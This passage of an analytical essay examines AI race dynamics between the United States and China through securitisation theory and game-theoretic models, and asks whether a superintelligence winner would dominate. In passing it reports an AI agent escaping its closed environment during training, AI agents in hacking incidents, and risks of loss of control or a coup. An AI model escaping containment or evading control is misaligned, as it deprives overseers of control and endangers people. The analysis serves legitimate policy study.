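He thinks it is realistic to persuade governments that AI threatens humanity as a whole. Scientists had some success doing this with the ozone layer and nuclear winter. A moratorium on superintelligence would disrupt far fewer lives than giving up fossil fuels, and because AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, they would find it harder to deny than oil companies did. But politicians can deny it too, as Trump and China's Foreign Ministry did in September 2026.

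### Does the national account cause the failure?

Futerman's post said that if national framing leads to macrosecuritisation failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. Readers found a flaw in this reasoning, and one objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response, so calling failure dangerous adds nothing. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point poorly and called the definition "quite slippery". He could imagine governments acting effectively without declaring an emergency on humanity's behalf. But he maintained that national framing causes macrosecuritisation failure, which is a claim about history that evidence could support or refute.

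To test that claim fairly, a historian would have to establish which account leaders believed before looking at what they did. A historian who infers from the outcome that leaders accepted the national account will always find that Sears was right.

Even a careful test would leave other explanations open, because the ten cases differ in many ways. None of the four successes clearly required a great power to give up something it considered vital. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, Moscow secretly kept its germ weapons, manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, and nuclear winter led to no treaty of its own. Among the failures, the slow responses to climate change and biodiversity loss were probably due more to the cost of acting than to fear of a rival. How much states had to give up may explain most of Sears's results about as well as the accounts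 leaders believed.

Rivalry may also come before the talk of national survival. Sears calls consensus or rivalry among the great powers the central dynamic, and governments that already distrust each other will listen to officials who describe a new technology as a national threat. Stalin had decided to build a bomb well before Baruch made his appeal. If the same is true of AI, persuading Washington to talk about humanity instead would leave the underlying rivalry in place. But such talk can also increase rivalry. Chinese officials have to judge American intentions partly from what American leaders say, so a president who talks of winning an AI race gives them a reason to compete.

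Matthew Rendall, who builds on Sears's work in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), pays more attention to timing. In a summary titled *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he points out that people disagreed in the 1940s about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, states relied on the weapons and found them hard to give up. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough to agree that it needs controlling.

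Rendall gives another reason why nuclear weapons still exist. They seem to make major wars rarer but the next one much worse, so each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to its successors. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, similarly find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent.

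On Rendall's account, a country could lose the chance of restraint without anyone declaring an emergency, if companies and armed forces came to depend on AI before people agreed on the danger. This makes an early alarm more valuable, even if it is first raised as a matter of national security.

One of Futerman's readers made a practical argument for such an alarm. In 2024, with Trump looking likely to return to power, the reader thought national security officials might be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get anything done, and accepted that approaching them would probably lead to a Manhattan Project. Futerman answered that doubts about one strategy were no reason to adopt another with such a poor record. Trump's June 2026 order gives the reader some support, because it gave the security agencies a role while Trump was dismissing warnings about humanity's survival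 as a hoax. It also gives Futerman some support, because it does nothing to slow development.

An official who cares only about the United States may still decide that the greatest danger to it is an uncontrollable AI system, including one built in California. Futerman's contrast between protecting the nation and protecting humanity also leaves this out, though he allows for it when he writes that a national emergency will lead to acceleration unless people see AGI itself as the threat. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that, with nuclear weapons, a state that neglects humanity's survival undermines its own. He recommends better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security".

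National reasoning has produced restraint before. Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan all signed treaties with a country they regarded as a deadly threat. But those treaties mostly limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. The historical cases include no clear example of a great power that believed an unbuilt weapon would decide its survival and then agreed not to build it. Whether a great power would do so is the question that matters for superintelligence, and on that question Futerman's worry is well founded.

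Declaring an emergency on behalf of humanity can go wrong too. Belfield warns that securitisation may justify "illegitimate or counterproductive policies". Hobson and Corry ask in the full title of *Existential security* (2023) whether the idea means safeguarding humanity or "globalising power", and Sears similarly asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" A government could bomb a rival's data centres and claim to be saving the species, much as some Americans wanted to attack Soviet atomic plants after the Baruch Plan failed. Strong language may also achieve very little. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has spoken of a "collective suicide pact" over climate change, according to E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, but he has no power to make governments act.

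### Treating AI as neither emergency

Other writers think both kinds of emergency rest on a poor comparison. Gibbons objects to the nuclear analogy partly because of who makes the decisions and how the harm comes about. She finds it useful for drawing attention to how much power one person has, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model. But no government has ever released nuclear weapons to the public, and a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour. A released model does its harm later, as many different people use it for hacking, fraud or biological weapons.

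Gibbons wants to create time and space for the US government to deal with the many threats AI may pose, which puts her closer to restraint than to mobilisation. Her comparison also suggests some fairly ordinary rules. Members of Congress have proposed that a president should need someone else's agreement to use nuclear weapons first, and a law could similarly require a company to get outside approval before releasing a dangerous model. But approval before release would come too late for some of the dangers visible in 2026, such as the AI agent that escaped from its closed environment at OpenAI while still in training.

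*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Barnhart's work on the Space Race, in which prestige drove much of the competition. Losing a race for prestige would embarrass a country but not threaten its survival, so it would have much less reason to risk everyone's safety to win.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), prefers to compare AI with nuclear winter, warning that equating it with a nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the arms race so dangerous. It recommends treating AI as a disruption that spreads unpredictably through global systems, and gives disinformation, political polarisation and fake media as examples already under way. A government that took this advice would pay more attention to present harms and how they reinforce one another, and less to a single catastrophic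 event. But nuclear winter is itself a threat to humanity, and one of the few that Sears thought states had taken seriously. The comparison concerns how a disaster might unfold, and gives little reason to think alarm is unnecessary. By 2026, AI agents had been involved in hacking incidents, which are more sudden than the slow damage CISAC lists.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for ordinary regulation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other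 places where mistakes can kill to adopt AI slowly, which would give governments time to learn and correct errors.

They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to prevent harm where possible and recover from it otherwise. This includes stronger defences against hacking and engineered diseases, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistle-blowers, and research on keeping AI agents under human control. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because such restrictions concentrate power while they last and fail once somebody else builds the same thing. They also doubt that competition always leads companies to neglect safety, because self-driving car firms with poor safety records fell behind. Their approach therefore rules out Aschenbrenner's Project and most moratoriums.

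Some of this is consistent with the advances of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that AI would get much better at solving problems, and a hospital still needs time to decide what to do with it. But slow adoption gives little protection in AI research itself, where the company that builds a system can start using it the same day. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude is only a rough estimate, but its rapid rise is hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades. If automated research greatly speeds up the next generation of systems, the rest of society may have to adapt to much more capable AI before it has finished adapting to today's.

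Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has limits. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, roughly a system that can do almost anything a person can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that governments should learn enough about the industry to notice a secret intelligence explosion. A government could do this through reporting rules, audits and its own technical staff, without first declaring that the nation or humanity was in mortal danger. But legislatures usually take years to pass such rules, and regulators take longer to learn to use them, so governments would have to start well before any intelligence explosion.

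## Whether rivalry forces a race

Aschenbrenner expects a safety treaty to fail because each government would have so much to gain by cheating. He thinks the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only for fear that the other will. Both games can end in a race that neither side wanted, so we can't tell which one two countries are playing just from the fact that they are racing. Reassurance can stop a race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

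### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, applies the dilemma to AI.

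In the AI version, two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for country A and then for country B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B can reason the same way, so both race and each gets 1 when they could have had 10. Even a reliable promise from B to hold back would not help, because A would take advantage of it by racing.

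Katzke and Futerman use the same payoffs except that a country racing alone gets 2:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table gives the 2 to the country that holds back alone and the 0 to the one that races. That must be a slip, because their text says a country should race if its rival does, which is true only with the payoffs in this order.)

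They put the lone racer's payoff so low because its rivals might attack to stop it, it might lose control of what it built, and a superintelligence that obeyed orders could end democracy at home. A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement would be in both countries' interest even if inspectors missed a lot.

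That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If a lone racer got 9, A would need to be more than 50% confident. If a lone racer got 2 but the country left behind got −20, because its rival could dictate terms to it forever, A would need to be more than 72% confident. A government can therefore be in a trust dilemma and still have good reason to race.

Two heads of AI companies have expressed preferences that fit a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. The interviewer's condition separates a trust dilemma, in which people would stop if they were sure the others would, from a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would like everyone to stop but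 would keep going even if the others stopped. But the answers committed neither man to anything, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### The nation's risk and humanity's

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would race despite the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China might then lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and the American government considers these equally bad. If it cares only about its own country's survival, it builds, because 10% is the lower risk.

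For humanity, however, holding back would be safer. If Chinese developers were also 10% likely to lose control, holding back would leave a 2% chance of losing control (10% of 20%), while building would make it 10%. Building would therefore halve the danger to the nation but make the danger to humanity five times as large. Compton, the physicist who had warned of German bombs in 1943, put humanity first in a similar case. When scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance.

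Few governments would go that far. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. But in Katzke and Futerman's example, even an American government that considered only its national interest would hold back if it thought China less than 10% likely to build the technology. That restraint depends on the government having good enough evidence about its rival.

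### The prize and the shared cost

Abraham and colleagues at RAND offer a simple way to tell the two games apart. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives a benefit *A* and the other a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

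The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating, namely the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If *c* is larger than this gain, the countries are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which is another name for a trust dilemma. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, so that the gain from accelerating is 2:

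| What happens | Country's payoff if *c* = 1 | Country's payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the cost is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but if the cost is 3, it does best by matching its rival.

The RAND paper and Katzke and Futerman describe the same game with different numbers, although the RAND title suggests the opposite of Katzke and Futerman's conclusion. Putting a gain of 1 and a shared cost of 9 into the RAND model produces exactly Katzke and Futerman's four payoffs. The confidence a country needs before it holds back equals the gain divided by the cost, which is one in nine with Katzke and Futerman's numbers and two in three in the right-hand column of the table.

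The disagreement is therefore about how large the shared danger is compared with the advantage of coming first. Katzke and Futerman consider the danger much larger. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open, saying that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma if both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root, another RAND researcher, finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

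A model can also produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues always loses on this measure, however dangerous the technology is. The paper leaves out catastrophe because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as a future one. Many officials may well think this way, but it makes the conclusion true by definition.

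*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, separates how likely a catastrophe is from how bad it would be. It replies to Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons, because a country can build a bomb and keep it in reserve, while those who fear AGI think building it amounts to using it. A country that held back from building AGI would then have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

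In the post's model, winning is worth *W*, losing control does harm *D*, and nothing changes if nobody builds. A country that builds alone, with probability *q* of losing control, can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. It prefers joint restraint if this is negative, that is, if *q* is more than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Ash's 50% would be right only if extinction were no worse than winning is good. At very low risks there may be no dilemma, because countries that expect more gain from winning than harm from losing would rather race than have everyone stop.

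This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of defeat alone cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the amount of trust a country needs. With a 20% chance of losing control and extinction nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. If defeat is three times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 62%. Ash's worry about being defenceless is therefore a serious reason to want good evidence about the rival, but it does not make an agreement irrational.

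### Playing more than once

Governments can revise their decisions every year, so a country deciding whether to accelerate has to consider how its rival will respond. Abraham and colleagues add this to their model. In each round there is a fixed chance that nobody develops AGI, in which case the countries earn ordinary profits from AI and choose again. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, each country can threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. That threat can keep both at the normal pace even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as they earn more when both keep to that pace than when both accelerate.

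The threat weakens as AGI gets closer. In the left-hand column of the table, a country gains 1 by accelerating alone. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, and there is a 90% chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, the normal pace is stable if it yields about 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If that chance falls to 50%, the normal pace has to yield 1 more per round. It may not yield more at all, since OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. So this kind of cooperation is most likely to fail when the stakes are highest, and it also depends on each country noticing when the other cheats.

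### A leader and a laggard

In the models so far, the two countries differ only in what they choose to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to start ahead. Two of its co-authors, Aguirre and Dung, have argued for restraint elsewhere, but the paper gives its formulas in full, so readers can check the results.

Each country either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone. If the winner paused, there is none. Four quantities determine what the countries do:

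- the leader's head start, Δ
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead
- the cost of catastrophe, *C*, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1

When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against one that pauses gets a boost, *B* = 0.15/σ. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A country will pause in response to a rival that pauses if

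*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*Q* − 1,

and will pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)*Q* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *Q*, because a country that would probably lose an even contest has the most to gain by cutting corners.

Suppose that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). A safe defeat is then worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. The formulas give these results for two evenly matched countries and for a leader with a head start of 0.2:

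| Outcome, as Roussel and colleagues name it | What the countries do | Evenly matched | Head start of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

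When the countries are evenly matched, trust matters over a wide range of values of *C*. If *C* is 2, each should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that the other will, but if *C* is 5, 20% confidence is enough.

If the leader has its head start and *C* stays at 2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both race. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the laggard wins. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51, so it pauses. When the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it races.

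This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a country well ahead has room to be careful even when its rival is not. It also means that the country behind is the most tempted to take risks, and American officials usually assume that country is China. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the laboratory. Volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end, and falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. They had far less to lose than a government would, so the experiment is better evidence about the temptation than about whether a state would give in to it.

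Other values of *W* and σ make restraint easier. If the loser shares some of the benefits, so that *W* is 0.7, two evenly matched countries are no longer certain to race once *C* reaches about 0.8. An agreement to share the gains from AI could therefore make racing less attractive even if the technology remained just as dangerous. The threshold is about the same with *W* at 1 if uncertainty doubles to 0.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

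### What "pause" means in the model

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, however, one of the countries always builds it. When both pause, the leading country is still more likely to win, and the winner builds a superintelligence that is completely safe. "Pause" therefore means that both countries develop the technology carefully, or stop for long enough to make it safe, rather than ban it permanently.

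A ban would offer different rewards, because neither country could hope for a safe win. Suppose a ban preserved today's balance, worth 0.5 to each country, and any country that broke it was sure to win the race. Cheating would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 until *C* reaches about 2.3. The corresponding threshold was 1.6 for two evenly matched countries in the original model, where each country chooses once between racing and pausing. On these assumptions, a ban is somewhat harder to sustain than careful development, but still possible if leaders think a catastrophe would be much worse than defeat.

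The model's assumption that a pause removes all the danger is also optimistic. If careful development still carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to about 2.0.

Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Abraham and colleagues about how a country should respond to a rival that is already racing. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that stays careful still faces the full danger and only reduces its chance of winning, so it should always join the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so a careful country makes everyone safer if it comes first. The leader may therefore pause alone, and both countries may pause without trusting each other. Which assumption is better depends on whether the first superintelligence would prevent others from being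 built. If a reckless loser could still build a dangerous system later, a careful winner would protect the world less than Roussel and colleagues suppose.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

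Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

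A team that knows it has a large lead can take precautions, but one that discovers a rival close behind has to drop them. In this model the second effect outweighs the first, so everyone is safest when no team knows how advanced any team is, including itself. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds the same two opposing effects, so more information can make a race either safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the competitors are. In the original model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Halving it cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

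The most hostile teams in this model consider a rival's victory exactly as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly exclude teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster. Someone who fears extinction would object that a disaster that kills everyone is much worse than losing, even to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow for this as one of their main changes, which gives hostile rivals a stronger selfish reason to hold back.

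In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of knowing whether a rival has stopped, as distinct from knowing how capable it is. In their model, two companies can each stop for good at any time. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point even though they compete. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens, because a company that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival followed.

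Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In one worked example, an endless race would soon lead to disaster, and companies take a while to detect that a rival has stopped. If each company thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, they race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race. Above 17%, the chance that two rational companies never stop falls quickly as each becomes more confident that the other is rational. At intermediate levels of confidence, faster detection can make things worse, because each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping first is safe again.

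*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whether they race depends on the risk of disaster they would face by getting ahead of that research. They race if the risk is low, and may either race or keep pace with safety research if it is intermediate. If the risk is high, racing for ever is not stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a time even if its rival does not.

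The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α, where α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so companies will hold back at smaller risks. Stronger rivalry (a higher β) reduces only the lower boundary, which widens the range in which the companies' expectations of each other decide the outcome.

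The companies in this model can restrain themselves even though they care only about profits. Restraint becomes harder if they can hide new systems for months before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar problem between countries. Both gain from mutual restraint, but an agreement still has to deter secret progress.

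### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that both sides assess the risk the same way. Suppose the American government accepts the left-hand column of the RAND table, where the shared cost is 1, and the Chinese government accepts the right-hand column, where it is 3. The United States will accelerate no matter what China does. China would have preferred joint restraint, but its best reply is to accelerate as well. A race therefore starts even if only one government doubts the danger.

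Whether rivalry forces a race therefore depends on how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread among experts and officials, but weaker evidence about the people who would make the decision, given that Trump and China's Foreign Ministry dismissed such fears in September 2026. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a state is not a single player. A president facing an election, for example, may care more about a visible lead than about long-term safety.

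Governments can also be wrong about their rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma this would make no difference, because each would race anyway, but in a trust dilemma a false report that the other side is racing can be enough to start a race. The missile gap showed how easily such a report can arise. Public statements can also start a race. American talk of winning makes Beijing less confident that Washington will hold back, and below some level of confidence China should race even if it would much rather not.

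## What winning would bring and what racing would risk

How much risk a government should accept in a race to build superintelligence depends on what it would gain by winning. Large risks might be justified if the winner could dictate terms to every other country. If winning brought only a richer economy and better drones, finishing second would be tolerable.

### Whether the winner would dominate

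Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden leap in AI would give a decisive advantage only if it also left a nuclear power unable to threaten retaliation. An intelligence explosion could produce the sudden leap. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreed slowdown "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". At that speed, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress.

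A country that far ahead might find and destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a shield that no missile could get through. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could overcome cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

Fearon gives the fullest reply, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can invade it without risking a nuclear attack. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side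 bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War therefore omits the most important factor, nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991.

To escape this auction, the owner of a superintelligence would have to destroy every enemy weapon at once or stop every one the enemy launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely, because thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an enemy has hidden 300 warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker has about a 5% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% each, there is a 26% chance that at least one survives.

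The chances might not be independent, since one flaw in a command network could disable many weapons together. Fearon answers that states can isolate these networks more thoroughly from the outside world, and that an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the enemy repaired the damage. States can also deploy decoys, randomly vary their missiles' paths or keep submarines in large lakes such as Baikal. They already respond to such threats. For example, fear of American missile defences seems to have encouraged Russia to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo.

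Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount what nobody can yet imagine. Guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, they argue, may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He argues that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, no policy can protect anyone. Racing would make little sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. The one exception he allows is that an AI able to control almost everyone's minds could defeat his countermeasures, though he considers this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Persuasion falls far short of mind control, but underestimating it would weaken Fearon's argument more than underestimating any other AI ability.

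Time is a bigger problem for Fearon. A new submarine takes years to build, but an intelligence explosion might be over in months. The attacker would face delays too. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, it would still need factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that robotics has progressed slowly, and they cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who expect military strength to keep depending on large numbers of weapons. An explosion confined to software would not produce those weapons quickly.

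The leader might also struggle to stay far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Rivals can close the gap by stealing a model's weights or training their own systems on its answers, and they can sabotage the leader's data centres.

A decisive advantage therefore remains possible, mainly if one country leaps ahead very fast and its rival has not prepared. A large but not decisive advantage is more plausible, and Fearon accepts that one could occur. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could break into its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a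 while.

### Three dangers that come with the prize

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know it. They argue that a race would then defeat its own purpose. To benefit from winning, a country would have to avoid a war over the project, keep control of what it built and preserve its own political system. If it had an 80% chance of doing each, it would have only about a 50% chance of doing all three.

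Racing risks war because a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a strong reason to act before the project succeeds. It might attack only data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the project could avoid provoking an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, though its electricity use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would all give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety. Without good security, China could steal the results and the United States would gain no lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

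It is unclear whether a government would start a war to stop a rival's programme. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players risk nothing by attacking. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the programme, and it is hard to imagine bombing a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop superintelligence first, then copy the technology and use it better.

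Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for a decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely, because only very rapid progress could produce such a lead. Engineers would then have little time to learn to control systems far more capable than any they had studied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that more capable systems are better subjects for safety research and can do some of it themselves. They are right, but much safety research consists of testing whether systems are dangerous, and the results are of little use to a country that cannot stop without losing the race.

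Even a superintelligence that did as it was told could destroy the democracy that built it. Whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. A coup normally needs soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that such a system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles and getting the public to agree to them would take the time and openness that a race removes. Aschenbrenner trusts America's constitutional checks, but the founders designed them for a government that needs the cooperation of many people.

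### If the lead would be large but not decisive

Many people who favour mobilisation would settle for much less than world domination. They expect advanced AI to make some country far richer and its armed forces far better, and they want that country to be the United States. Katzke and Futerman's charge of self-contradiction doesn't apply to them, because they never assumed that the winner would dominate the world. Whether they should race depends on how much of each danger remains if winning brings a smaller advantage.

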